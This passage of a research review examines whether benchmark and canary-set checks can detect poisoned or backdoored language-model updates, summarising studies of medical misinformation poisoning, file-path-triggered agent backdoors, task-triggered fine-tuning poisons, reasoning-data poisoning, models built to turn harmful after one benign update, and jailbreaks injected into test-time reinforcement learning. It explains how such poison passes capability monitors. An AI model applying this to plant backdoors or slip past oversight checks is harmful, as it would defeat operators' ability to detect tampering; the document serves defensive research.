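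The measured change in capability depends on which model the researchers compared the poisoned one with. Comparing it with a second model trained on the same data without the poison isolates the poison's effect. Comparing it with its own earlier version gives the capability drop that an operator would measure, but the unpoisoned part of the training also contributes to that drop.

### The same training with and without poison

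Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with this misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models scored as well on the public benchmarks routinely used for medical models as models trained on the uncorrupted data.

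*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) uses poisoning defensively. A dataset's owner adds text that makes any model trained on the dataset give a secret response to a secret prompt, which later helps to prove that somebody used the data. The researchers trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights from scratch, with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. The largest model learned the secret responses so well that an unpoisoned model would have less than a 1 in 10⁵⁴ chance of matching it by luck.

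They also trained a clean model of each size and tested all the models on six benchmarks. On average, the nine poisoned models scored between 0.5 points below and 0.35 points above the clean ones, with a mean difference of −0.05. But these models had little ability to lose. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, every model scored between 23.9% and 25.9%, and guessing among four options gives 25%. The result shows that a tiny amount of poison did not slow the models' learning, but it is weaker evidence that a capable model would keep its ability to reason.

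In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used larger models and tested them at each stage of training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that issues commands to a computer. The most successful backdoor made the agent run the attacker's command when a user's request contained a certain kind of file path.

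In the largest model, this backdoor worked on about half of single attempts, and it worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The poisoned models never produced the command on 300 ordinary requests without a trigger. Their ability scores were close to those of a model trained without poison.

| Test of the 4-billion-weight model | Without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|
| Five general benchmarks, after pretraining | 58.3% | 58.5% |
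| Start of the command correct, after all training | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Whole command correct, after all training | 11.9% | 11.5% |

The differences on the command tests are about eight requests out of 300 in one direction and one in the other, so neither is evidence of a real change. The figures without poison come from a single training run, and the general benchmark average includes poisoned models whose backdoor rarely worked. This weakness in the average doesn't affect the command tests, which cover only the more effective of the two kinds of poison. The smaller models showed the same pattern.

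In this experiment, the poison entered during pretraining, before any checkpoint that an operator would normally choose as a reference. An operator who downloaded such a model and updated it would be comparing one poisoned version with another. Even if the poison had made the model less capable, the reference score would already reflect that loss.

### Ten poisoned examples in a thousand

An attacker can also poison the update itself. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, ranging from 2 billion to 32 billion weights, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The attacker wants the model to mention a particular year, place, animal or name in its answers to one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title. The attack needs no separate trigger because the task itself brings out the behaviour.

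Across 16 versions of the attack, the attacker's content appeared in 38.8% of the poems on average. In 11 of the 12 models, at least one version succeeded more than 70% of the time. On unrelated tasks, the content appeared in only 0.47% of answers. An operator could find this change by asking for poems and counting how often a given year appeared, but would first have to suspect that the attack involved both poems and years.

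Sun and colleagues then ran three standard benchmarks on the original models and on versions poisoned with one of the strongest attacks. HellaSwag tests common sense by asking for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and ARC-Challenge consists of difficult school science questions. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Average change | Largest fall | Largest rise | Models that improved |
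|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 3 of 12 |
| HellaSwag | −0.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 5 of 12 |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 9 of 12 |

Across all 36 pairs of model and benchmark, scores change by an average of 1.0 point in either direction, but the rises and falls nearly cancel, leaving an average gain of 0.1 points. The largest change is an improvement of 3.4 points. The paper's text gives the number of improvements as 16, though its table of results contains 17.

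An operator would almost never detect these changes. If each model's ability changed by its average change over the three benchmarks, the alarm on the paired 500-question test described earlier would go off for about 5% of the poisoned updates. It goes off equally often for updates that change nothing, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Llama 3.1 8B lost the most of the 12 models, 0.7 points on average, and the alarm would go off for a loss of that size about one time in eight.

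The comparison is with the original models, so it can't show what the 10 poisoned examples did by themselves. Sun and colleagues attribute the rises and falls in score to random fluctuation. That seems doubtful for some of the changes, because MMLU and HellaSwag each contain more than 10,000 questions, and a two-point change on a test that large is unlikely to be chance. Nine of the 12 models also got slightly worse on MMLU. There may be a small real loss, but fine-tuning on the 1,000 honest examples could have caused it. If so, a check for lost capability would flag clean updates just as often.

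In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained three of the models on the same poisoned data, both with LoRA, which trains a small add-on, and with full training, which changes every weight. The average attack success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full training. On the three benchmarks, the LoRA versions lost an average of 0.5 points and the fully trained ones gained 0.4. The LoRA versions, where the attack succeeded more often, did score slightly lower, but the two methods also used different learning rates. The difference is less than a point, so an operator couldn't use these scores to tell whether the attack had worked.

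### Reasoning data that improves the model

Data that makes a model much better can also contain poison. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, studied collections of worked solutions, which developers download to teach their models to reason step by step. They altered some of the reasoning in 10 of 1,000 solutions but left the questions and the correct final answers unchanged. The altered solutions were all about organic chemistry, but they were meant to produce a behaviour concerning online privacy.

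The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 14B. In one version of the attack, the model learned to recommend a particular VPN, a service that hides a user's internet traffic. In the other, it learned to exaggerate how much anonymity VPNs give.

| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME24 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0% | 39.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Poisoned to recommend a VPN | 88.2% | 51.0% | 33.3% | 69% |
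| Poisoned to exaggerate anonymity | 88.2% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 22% |

MATH-500 and AIME24 test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. The paper reports these improvements as gains of 10% to 15%, but they are percentage points. The gain on AIME24 is four more problems solved out of 30.

The baseline is the original model, before training on any of the worked solutions. The gains probably came from the 990 untouched solutions and the sound reasoning that remained in the other 10. Chaudhari and colleagues also varied the share of poison, starting from none. Attack success rose to more than 80% at 2% poison, while the benchmark scores stayed stable and above the original model's. The poison therefore neither helped nor harmed reasoning much in this experiment.

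An operator would see only the improvement. Even if the poison had lowered the model's MATH-500 score by three points, the update would still have raised it by ten overall, and a rule that rejects updates when scores fall would have accepted it. To measure the three-point loss, the operator would have to train another model on a clean version of the data, but an operator who had a clean version could use it for the update instead.

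An operator could instead require an update to improve the model as much as similar data usually does. This might catch poison that spoils otherwise useful training. But here the poisoned data improved the model about as much as the clean data did, so it would probably have passed even this stricter test.

In some of the experiments, an alarm based on falling scores would have been most likely to go off where the attack was weakest. Training on the reasoning data lowered the benchmark scores of models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights but raised those of larger models, and the attack worked better in the larger models. Attack success and benchmark scores also rose together over the first few passes through the data.

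In the clearest case, an honest update made after the poisoning caused the loss of capability. Chaudhari and colleagues gave a poisoned 3-billion-parameter model two rounds of preference training on 10,000 mathematics examples. The attack success rate fell from 60% to 51%, and the MATH-500 score fell from 63.8% to 51.2%. An operator who rejected the update because of the lower score would have gone back to the more thoroughly poisoned version. The researchers suggest that the new examples conflicted with the reasoning style the model had just learned, so the training weakened some useful behaviors along with the harmful one.

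### Gains from random rewards and wrong solutions

Reasoning scores can rise even when training has much cruder faults, introduced with no intent to harm. Reinforcement learning on mathematics normally rewards a model for correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave rewards at random instead, and the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct ones by 29.1. The faulty rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, so the researchers suspect that training brought out an ability Qwen already had, such as reasoning in computer code.

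Models can also learn from worked solutions that contain mistakes. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on long solutions that ended in wrong answers. Its accuracy was only 3.2% lower than after training on correct solutions. Shuffling or deleting the steps lowered accuracy much more, which suggests that the model was mainly learning how to organise its reasoning. A poisoner who replaced correct solutions with plausible wrong ones would therefore be hard to detect with a capability check.

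Contaminated tests may explain much of the gain from random rewards. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it completed the rest word for word more than half the time. It had probably seen the questions during its original training. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance on these problems, while random and incorrect rewards did not.

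This reply limits what the random-reward result shows about reasoning, but it makes the operator's problem worse. If a model has memorised the test, its score can rise by 20 points even when training teaches it nothing. A canary set of newly written problems would have shown that the faulty rewards were not helping, but the operator would have seen only a lack of progress, which is harder to recognise than a falling score and has many innocent causes.

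### What passing a test can't guarantee about the next update

All these experiments tested models that already had the unwanted behaviour, but a model may also behave well until an honest update changes it. Something similar happened to the agents that Hu and colleagues trained. In the largest model, the file-path backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on an average of 30% of prompts after pretraining, and 92% after fine-tuning on clean examples. The researchers explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format it would use as an agent, so the clean training allowed the backdoor to take effect.

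Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved that testing a model's answers can never rule out such a change. They start with a list of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a question and an answer the model must not give. A model is aligned if it gives none of these answers. It is robust, for a particular set of update data, if it remains aligned after one step of training on that data, whatever the size of the step. The proof then goes as follows:

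1. Take any aligned model that meets some mild technical conditions, and write its last stage as two matrices of weights, so that an input x to that stage becomes W₂W₁x.
2. Choose an invertible matrix A. Replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The A and its inverse cancel, so the new model gives exactly the same output as the old one for every input.
3. Train both models for one step on the same data. The change in each matrix depends on the values in the other, so the same step alters the two models differently.
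4. If the model has enough internal dimensions, there is a choice of A for which this one step produces a forbidden answer.

For every aligned model, there is therefore another model that passes exactly the same tests before the update and fails after it. This holds even if the tester can ask unlimited questions and the update data has nothing to do with the forbidden answers.

A model with two weights shows how two versions with identical outputs can differ after the same kind of training step. Suppose the output is w₂ × w₁ × x. One version has both weights equal to 1, and the other has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, so both return x. Suppose a training step subtracts from each weight 0.01 times the other. In the first version, both weights become 0.99, and the output falls by about 2%. In the second, w₂ becomes 0.1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0, and the output is zero for every input. A real model has thousands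 of dimensions instead of one, which makes it possible to choose the direction of the change as well as its size.

According to Bakman and colleagues' summary of a second theorem, a single step can bring out as many as h − 1 forbidden answers from a model whose hidden layer has h dimensions. More can therefore be hidden in larger models, and passing a test does not show an upper limit on the amount.

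The theorems show that such models exist, but not how often ordinary training produces one. The proof relies on choosing A to suit one particular set of update data, which an attacker might not know. The theorems also describe a plain gradient step, while developers usually train with more elaborate methods.

To test whether the problem also occurs in practice, the researchers trained language models, including Llama 3.2 3B, to have this weakness. The models passed standard tests of safety, honesty and privacy, but after one step of training on harmless instructions, they answered dangerous requests, lied and revealed information that earlier training had removed. The effect persisted across different step sizes and hundreds of further steps, so an attacker doesn't need to know the operator's exact training settings. Because the researchers created the weakness deliberately, the experiments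 provide little evidence about whether it can arise by accident.

The proof covers only tests run before an update. It doesn't rule out detecting the change by testing the model again afterwards, when the forbidden answers have become visible, or by inspecting the weights or hidden states. This supports checking after every update, as the accept-or-reject rule does, but the checks need to include safety tests. The altered models kept their general usefulness after the update, so a canary set of reasoning problems would have missed the change that a repeat of the safety tests would have caught.

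An alarm would also lead investigators to the wrong update. The update that brought out the behaviour contained only harmless data, and the tampering happened earlier, in a model that had passed every test. Restoring the reference checkpoint would remove the behaviour but keep the weakness, and the next harmless update could bring the behaviour back.

### Public benchmarks and small doses

Most of these studies used well-known benchmarks and very little poison. Perhaps a better test, or a heavier attack, would have shown a loss.

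Benchmarks can miss a loss of capability, because a model that has memorised the answers may keep its score after its reasoning has deteriorated. This is a particular worry with Qwen models on MATH-500, the combination Chaudhari and colleagues used, although their model also improved on two other tests. Memorisation is less likely to explain why so many other scores stayed level. The scores in *PoisonForge* were far from perfect and moved by a point or two in both directions, so training could still change them. Hu and colleagues also tested their agents on writing working commands, rather than answering multiple-choice questions, and found no loss there either.

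Keeping the test questions secret would probably not have changed these results. Secrecy helps against an attacker who adjusts the poison until the model passes a known test, as the attackers in the BaFFLe experiments tried to do. Sun and colleagues didn't need to do this, because their poison affected one kind of task and left the rest of the model's behaviour almost untouched. A secret test on other subjects would most likely have shown the same small changes.

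The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in English, so a broader test might have found more losses. Poisoned models could have lost skill in other languages, or the ability to hold a conversation, as some honestly fine-tuned models did. But because honest training can cause the same losses, a broader test would raise the false positive rate along with the detection rate.

There is some evidence that larger doses of poison can raise a model's scores. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) raised benchmark scores and planted a working backdoor in all 30 settings they tried, with poison making up 2% to 10% of the data.

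The share of poisoned examples is also a poor guide to how much they damage a model's capabilities. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained models on datasets in which every example was poisoned to make the models favour a chosen person, country or religion. Each example was a short, ordinary answer to an ordinary question, and filters had removed any visible reference to the target. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 8B named Ronald Reagan in 74% of its answers to questions about its favourites, compared with none after training on clean data of the same kind. Training on competent answers is unlikely to make a model worse at mathematics or grammar.

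In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, Ministral lost 6.7 points when trained only on openly harmful data. But attackers can often get what they want by poisoning 1% of the training data, so they have little reason to poison more. If the loss shrank in proportion to the share of harmful data, which is a crude assumption, Ministral would lose 0.07 points at 1%. The paired test would need more than a million questions to detect a loss that small.

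## Test-time reinforcement learning: injected prompts and lost reasoning

A small amount of poisoned data barely changed the scores of models whose other training data was sound. Test-time reinforcement learning has no sound data to rely on, because the model trains without correct answers on the questions it receives during use and treats its own most common answer to each as correct. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) reports lower mathematics scores in all 15 experiments that mixed harmful prompts into this training than in runs without them. The poisoning studies found no effect this consistent, so test-time reinforcement learning is a good case for testing whether lost ability can signal tampering.

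### Learning from a majority vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the method. For each question, it has four steps:

1. The model writes many answers, 64 in the main experiments, choosing its words partly at random.
2. A program extracts the final result ŷᵢ from each answer i and finds the most common result, y.
3. Each answer gets the reward R(ŷᵢ, y), which is 1 if ŷᵢ = y and 0 if not.
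4. Training adjusts the weights to make the rewarded answers more likely.

Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. The five answers of 12 earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The training algorithm then subtracts the average reward (0.625) and divides by the standard deviation (0.48), so each 12 counts as +0.77 and each other answer as −1.29. The model becomes more likely to answer 12, whether or not 12 is right. If all eight answers had been 12, each would have earned the average reward, and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

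A wrong majority vote does limited harm because many of the resulting rewards can still be correct. If the right answer is 20 and the model produces 15, 15, 9, 12, 18, 20, 7 and 30, the two 15s are wrongly rewarded and the 20 is not, but the other five answers correctly get no reward. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right only 37% of the time at first, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

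The method can improve a model considerably. On AMC, a set of easier competition problems, Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 35.6% to 68.1% and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 23.3% to 32.3%. The models had trained on these same problems, though without the correct answers.

### Adding other prompts to the mathematics

Khattar and colleagues applied the method to five Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. In the clean runs, the models trained only on AMC problems. In a second set of runs, the researchers added jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with harmful requests. They used three public collections of jailbreaks, one of them tailored to Llama 3 8B, and added six jailbreaks for every ten AMC problems. In a third set, they added ordinary, harmless instructions instead. The table shows the percentage of AMC answers that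 were correct, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

| Model | Before training | AMC only | + JailbreakV-28k | + WildJailbreak | + Llama Artifacts | + harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 10.7 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 24.0 | 37.7 | 35.0 | 32.3 | 36.0 | 33.7 |
| Llama 1B | 6.2 | 10.8 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3B | 22.0 | 31.5 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 21.7 | 16.9 |
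| Llama 8B | 6.5 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 9.5 |

The reasoning tax is the gap between the clean run and a run with added prompts. With harmful prompts, it ranged from 1.5 to 14.0 points and averaged 6.8. The Llama models lost 9.4 points on average, and the Qwen models lost 2.9.

The individual figures are uncertain. Khattar and colleagues don't state the number of AMC problems, but *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 83. This fits the 50 harmless instructions in the last column, since 50 is about 60% of 83. Each problem therefore makes up 1.2 points, and the smallest taxes amount to one or two problems. Khattar and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much their results would vary by chance.

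The paper also gives two scores for the clean run of Llama 8B, 14.0% in the comparison with harmful prompts and 11.0% in the comparison with harmless ones. One of them may be an error. If they come from separate runs, repeating the training can change the score by three points, and four of the 15 taxes are smaller than that.

The overall pattern is still unlikely to be chance. For each of the five models, the clean run scored higher than all four runs with added prompts. If those prompts made no difference, the clean run would score highest for any given model one time in 5, and for all five models one time in 3,125.

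Part of the tax may come from less practice on mathematics, however. The researchers extended the mixed runs from 250 steps to 350 so that the models would see as much mathematics as before. But with 50 other prompts added to the 83 problems, this would have taken about 400 steps, so the mixed runs probably had about 13% less practice on AMC. That might explain some of the smaller taxes, but it can't explain why some models ended up worse than they started.

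### How voting makes answers alike

Khattar and colleagues attribute the results to how the vote assigns rewards. When an answer contains no number, the program uses the answer's last word or word fragment as the result. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, so their results match and earn rewards, while harmful answers end in many different ways and produce weaker majorities. In either case, training strengthens what the model already did most often.

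The researchers found in the training logs that stock phrases had spread to the models' math solutions. Llama 8B opened many solutions with almost the same words regardless of the problem. Llama 1B, trained with WildJailbreak prompts, often called a problem a classic and answered 0. Its final score of 1.2% matches what a model would get by giving the same answer to all 83 problems and getting one right.

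The loss of variety within a single question follows from the reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse the share p of answers that agree with the majority. One round of training can multiply the odds p ÷ (1 − p) by at most

e^(1/β),

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous model. If this factor is 2 and 40% of answers agree at first, the share can rise to 57%, 73%, 84% and then 91% in four rounds. Real updates move only part of the way. But as long as the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely, the share approaches 100%, even if the answer is wrong. Khattar and colleagues trained without such a penalty, which may have made their losses larger.

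This doesn't explain why refusing harmful requests should affect mathematics. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a possible reason, which is that all questions share the same weights. In Ding's simplified model, each question has two possible answers and the vote uses three samples. If the model gives the first answer with probability p, the average pull towards that answer is

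F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

A negative value is a pull towards the other answer. As p rises above 50%, the pull gets stronger until p reaches about 79%, then weakens. Suppose half the questions lean towards the first answer and half towards the second, and a chance fluctuation nudges all of them slightly towards the first. While the model is still undecided, the vote pulls harder on the questions that lean towards the first answer and more weakly on the others. The nudge therefore grows and may eventually pull every question to the same answer.

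The number of questions matters because each one's own leaning gets only a small share of the training, while all of them contribute to a change they have in common. With more questions, the individual answers take longer to settle and the common nudge has more time to grow. Ding estimates that collapse begins at about

N = ln(1/δ) ÷ (λ² × G)

questions. Here δ is the size of the initial nudge, λ is how strongly the answers depend on what the questions share, and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. Halving λ would quadruple the number of questions needed.

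Simulations confirmed the formula. In a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. However, the theory's predictions of which runs would collapse were poorly calibrated.

Ding did not study injected prompts. Still, fifty prompts that mostly end in the same kind of refusal could together push the model strongly in one direction, which would fit the stock phrases in the logs. The harmless instructions fit this explanation less well. Khattar and colleagues suggest that training on them rewarded following instructions, but answers to open-ended instructions presumably end in as many ways as harmful answers do, so the votes should have been weak. Their study also doesn't measure how much variety the mixed runs lost compared with the clean ones.

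Models also lose variety in clean runs. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen3 models on three sets of mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks, giving 30 comparisons with the original models. The average accuracy of a single answer rose in 28 comparisons, but the chance that at least one of 16 answers was right fell in 24.

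In the most extreme case, the larger model trained on AIME 2024 and then solved 20.0% of those problems (six of 30), whether it had one attempt or 16. Before training, it had solved 12.0% with one attempt and 39.4% with 16. An ordinary accuracy test would have shown only the improvement, while an alarm for lost variety would have gone off even though there was no attacker.

### A loss that doesn't depend on harm

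The harmless instructions lowered scores by 0.4 to 14.6 points, with an average of 5.1. The 14.6-point loss, for Llama 3B, was the largest in the study. For Llama 8B, the researchers calculated a loss of 1.5 points from the lower of the two clean scores; the higher one would make it 4.5. An operator whose users ask for poems and recipes as well as solutions to equations could therefore see much the same loss as an operator under attack.

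The loss of reasoning ability also gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed. Khattar and colleagues tested each model on further jailbreaks from the collection used in its training and had Llama Guard judge whether the answers were harmful. After training on harmful prompts, the model gave fewer harmful answers in 13 of the 15 experiments. The rate of harmful answers stayed the same in one experiment and rose in another. For Qwen 0.5B, it fell from 74% to 0% with one collection.

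In the experiment where harmful answers increased from 82% to 94%, Qwen 1.5B had one of the smallest taxes, 1.7 points. Llama 8B had the largest tax from harmful prompts, 14.0 points, but its rate of harmful answers to the jailbreaks barely changed, from 90% before training to 88% afterwards. The harmless instructions made all five models more harmful, by 2 to 16 percentage points.

Some of the apparent gains in safety may come from damage to the model, as in *TamperTest*. Llama 1B stopped giving harmful answers to one collection of prompts, but it also lost almost all of its ability to solve mathematics problems. An operator would be right to reject such an update, but the lower mathematics score would not show that the model had become dangerous.

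A stronger attack, which combined harmful requests and mathematics problems in the same prompts, made some models both more harmful and less capable. Llama 8B's rate of harmful answers on a separate set of jailbreaks rose from about 1% to 45%, and its AMC accuracy fell to 3.3%, about half its starting level. Two other versions of this attack caused no lasting rise in harmful answers, but the models still failed to improve at mathematics, so the loss of progress was more consistent than the harm.

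Khattar and colleagues also tried withholding rewards whenever the majority answer was not a number. In the one example they show with ordinary jailbreaks, this removed both the change in behaviour and the reasoning tax. It did not stop the combined prompts.

### The clean run an operator doesn't have

An operator of a deployed system has no clean run for measuring the reasoning tax and can compare only with the reference checkpoint, the model before test-time training. Accuracy fell below that checkpoint's in only 8 of the 15 experiments with harmful prompts, and three of those drops were 0.3 points or less. On average, the models finished 1.6 points above it.

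Qwen 1.5B shows the difference most clearly. With JailbreakV prompts in its training, its accuracy rose from 24.0% to 35.0%. The researchers count this as a tax of 2.7 points because the clean run reached 37.7%, but an operator would see a gain of 11 points and approve the update. The model also improved by 12 points in the only one of these experiments that made a model more harmful. In all eight experiments where accuracy fell below its starting level, the model became safer.

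The next table applies a threshold of two points to both comparisons and counts how often the alarm would go off.

| The alarm goes off if accuracy is more than 2 points below | Harmful prompts added | Harmless instructions added |
|---|---|---|
| The clean run | 12 of 15 | 3 of 5 |
| The starting model | 4 of 15 | 1 of 5 |

The likelihood ratio is about 1.3 in both rows, so an alarm would hardly change the odds that someone had injected harmful prompts. Having the clean run would make the check three times as sensitive to harmful prompts, but also to harmless ones. With the higher clean score for Llama 8B, four of the five harmless runs would set off the alarm in the first row, and the ratio would be 1. The runs are very few and come from only five models, so the true ratio could be somewhat higher or lower.

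A fall below the starting level would be more informative if the comparison were only with pure mathematics training, since all five clean runs improved. But it would be evidence that something other than mathematics had entered the training. An operator could find that out more easily by looking at the prompts, about 38% of which were jailbreaks in these experiments.

An operator without a clean run could perhaps compare a run with the model's usual gain. Three groups have published clean AMC results for Llama 3.2 3B, with similar gains of 9.5 points (Khattar and colleagues), 11.4 points (Wang and colleagues) and 11.9 points (Zuo and colleagues). All four mixed runs of this model ended below its starting score, so they would stand out even though the three groups used different settings.

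The record would work less well for Qwen 1.5B. Its two published clean gains are 11.6 and 13.7 points, and the run that made it more harmful gained 12.0, so that run would look normal. A deployed model is also rarely given the same 83 problems twice. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the effect of clean training on this model's score ranged from a gain of 11.6 points to a loss of 28.6, depending on the benchmark, so a record from one set of questions doesn't reliably predict the change on another.

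AMC isn't a held-out test in these experiments either, because the models were trained on the same problems used to evaluate them. The reasoning tax is partly a failure to learn those problems. A canary set contains different questions, and its score needn't move in the same direction. When Zhou and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3 model on AIME 2024, its single-answer accuracy rose from 10.0% to 16.7% on those problems but fell from 5.5% to 4.6% on the following year's. An operator would have to measure the tax again on unseen questions before using it to set a threshold.

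### Collapse without an attacker

Clean training can also lower a model's score more than the harmful prompts did. Wang and colleagues applied the basic voting method to five models on six benchmarks. In 7 of the 30 cases, the model finished below its starting score or collapsed before training ended. In the worst completed run, Qwen2.5 1.5B fell 28.6 points, from 39.5% to 10.9%, on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro. Outside the combined attack, none of Khattar and colleagues' harmful prompts lowered a model more than 6.5 points below its starting score.

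Longer training on large sets of questions makes collapse more likely. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,398 problems with majority votes. Its accuracy on other tests improved for the first 400 to 600 steps, about as fast as when training with correct answers, then fell. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. These responses earn the highest possible reward because their answers always agree.

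On the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the same method made the model's answers less varied without reducing accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that, with so few problems, the model's answers soon became consistent and it had nothing more to learn from them.

He et al. found a similar difference when they varied the number of problems but not the number of training steps. Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. In three repetitions, it never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. The 133 prompts in a mixed AMC run would be close to the stable range for that model, but other models behave differently. On a large set of problems, Llama 3.1 8B failed within 40 steps, while Qwen2.5 1.5B lasted until about step 200. This may partly explain why the Llama models lost more than the Qwen models when Khattar et al. added other prompts.

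More stable training would make an unexpected fall more informative. Wang and colleagues made updates more conservative when the vote was close and brought back earlier unanimous answers when a later vote contradicted them. With these changes, Qwen2.5 1.5B's score on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions rose to 45.3% instead of falling to 10.9%. Zhou and colleagues kept the majority vote but gave larger rewards to answers with unusual reasoning, which preserved more variety. Neither group tested its method with injected prompts, so it is unclear whether either would also reduce the reasoning tax.

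Without such methods, an operator can still use a held-out test to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of their training problems, about 174, with their correct answers. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same step as performance on all the other tests, so stopping at that peak gave close to the best results on each. The operator only needs to know that the model is getting worse, so this works whether the later decline comes from an attacker, a mixture of ordinary requests or the voting itself.

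## Secret reference sets for checking test-time updates

Shafayat and colleagues could test their models on 174 held-out problems because they were following one long training run. A service that trains on every request may have to check its model thousands of times an hour, each time before the user gets an answer. Its canary set has to be small, take little compute to run, and stay secret from users whose requests could tamper with the model.

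A test is slow when the model has to write out its answers. If a canary set has 500 mathematics problems and the model writes 300 tokens on each, every check requires 150,000 tokens, and the model has to produce each answer one token at a time. The operator can instead store 200 answers of about 15 tokens each and measure how well the model predicts them. That leaves only 3,000 answer tokens to score, and the model can process all the tokens of an answer at once. This method also needs no judge model, which broken outputs can mislead.

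Watching the training signal would take even less computation, because the system calculates it anyway. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that forecast time series such as traffic and electricity use. The monitor used the same forecast errors that guided the updates. If the order of the errors carried no information, the classical version of the test would raise a false alarm in at most 5% of runs, but it raised one in all 180 runs on uncorrupted data. Successive forecasts overlapped, so one unusual stretch of data affected many errors in a row. Adaptation also hid lasting changes, because the updated model's errors soon returned to normal while the frozen original's stayed high. A check therefore needs data that isn't used for training and a stored reference checkpoint.

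### What perplexity adds to right and wrong

The perplexity of a fixed text with n tokens is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after reading everything before it. For a single token, this is 1 ÷ p. If an update lowers the probability of the correct letter in a multiple-choice question from 0.90 to 0.60, the model still picks that letter and the score stays the same, but the perplexity rises from 1.11 to 1.67.

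*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. It divided the spread of scores between different models by the variation between the last few checkpoints of one training run. Scoring how well a model predicts the correct answer, instead of whether it gives that answer, raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on a set of short programming tasks. Using only 16 of the subjects in MMLU also gave a higher ratio than using the whole benchmark. However, these were small models in pretraining that could hardly solve the mathematics and programming problems, so the gain is probably smaller for a capable model. The experiments also involved no tampering.

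Greater sensitivity can also make a test less informative about harm. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. This distinguished 290 altered versions of five models from the originals with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test using 100 algebra questions. The difference is within the margin of error, but running the "x" test hourly would cost $0.14 a year instead of $332. It suits a customer who wants to know whether a provider has quietly changed a model. But an operator who has just updated a model already knows that it has changed, and the test doesn't show whether the change matters.

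The test also had trouble detecting small LoRA updates, as did the other methods in the comparison. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full training. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) detects small changes by using inputs on which the model is almost undecided between two next tokens, so that a slight change in the weights can change the output. This method requires only the model's visible output and costs a thirtieth as much as existing methods. An operator could fill a canary set with such questions, but harmless updates would change the answers too.

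A check on well-chosen text can still protect a model from ordinary damage. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) let small language models train on their own output as the models generated it. A typical update made a model better at predicting the text it had just trained on and worse at predicting the next passage from a real book. After 128,000 tokens, the smallest model's perplexity on such passages was about 20 times that of a copy that discarded its updates.

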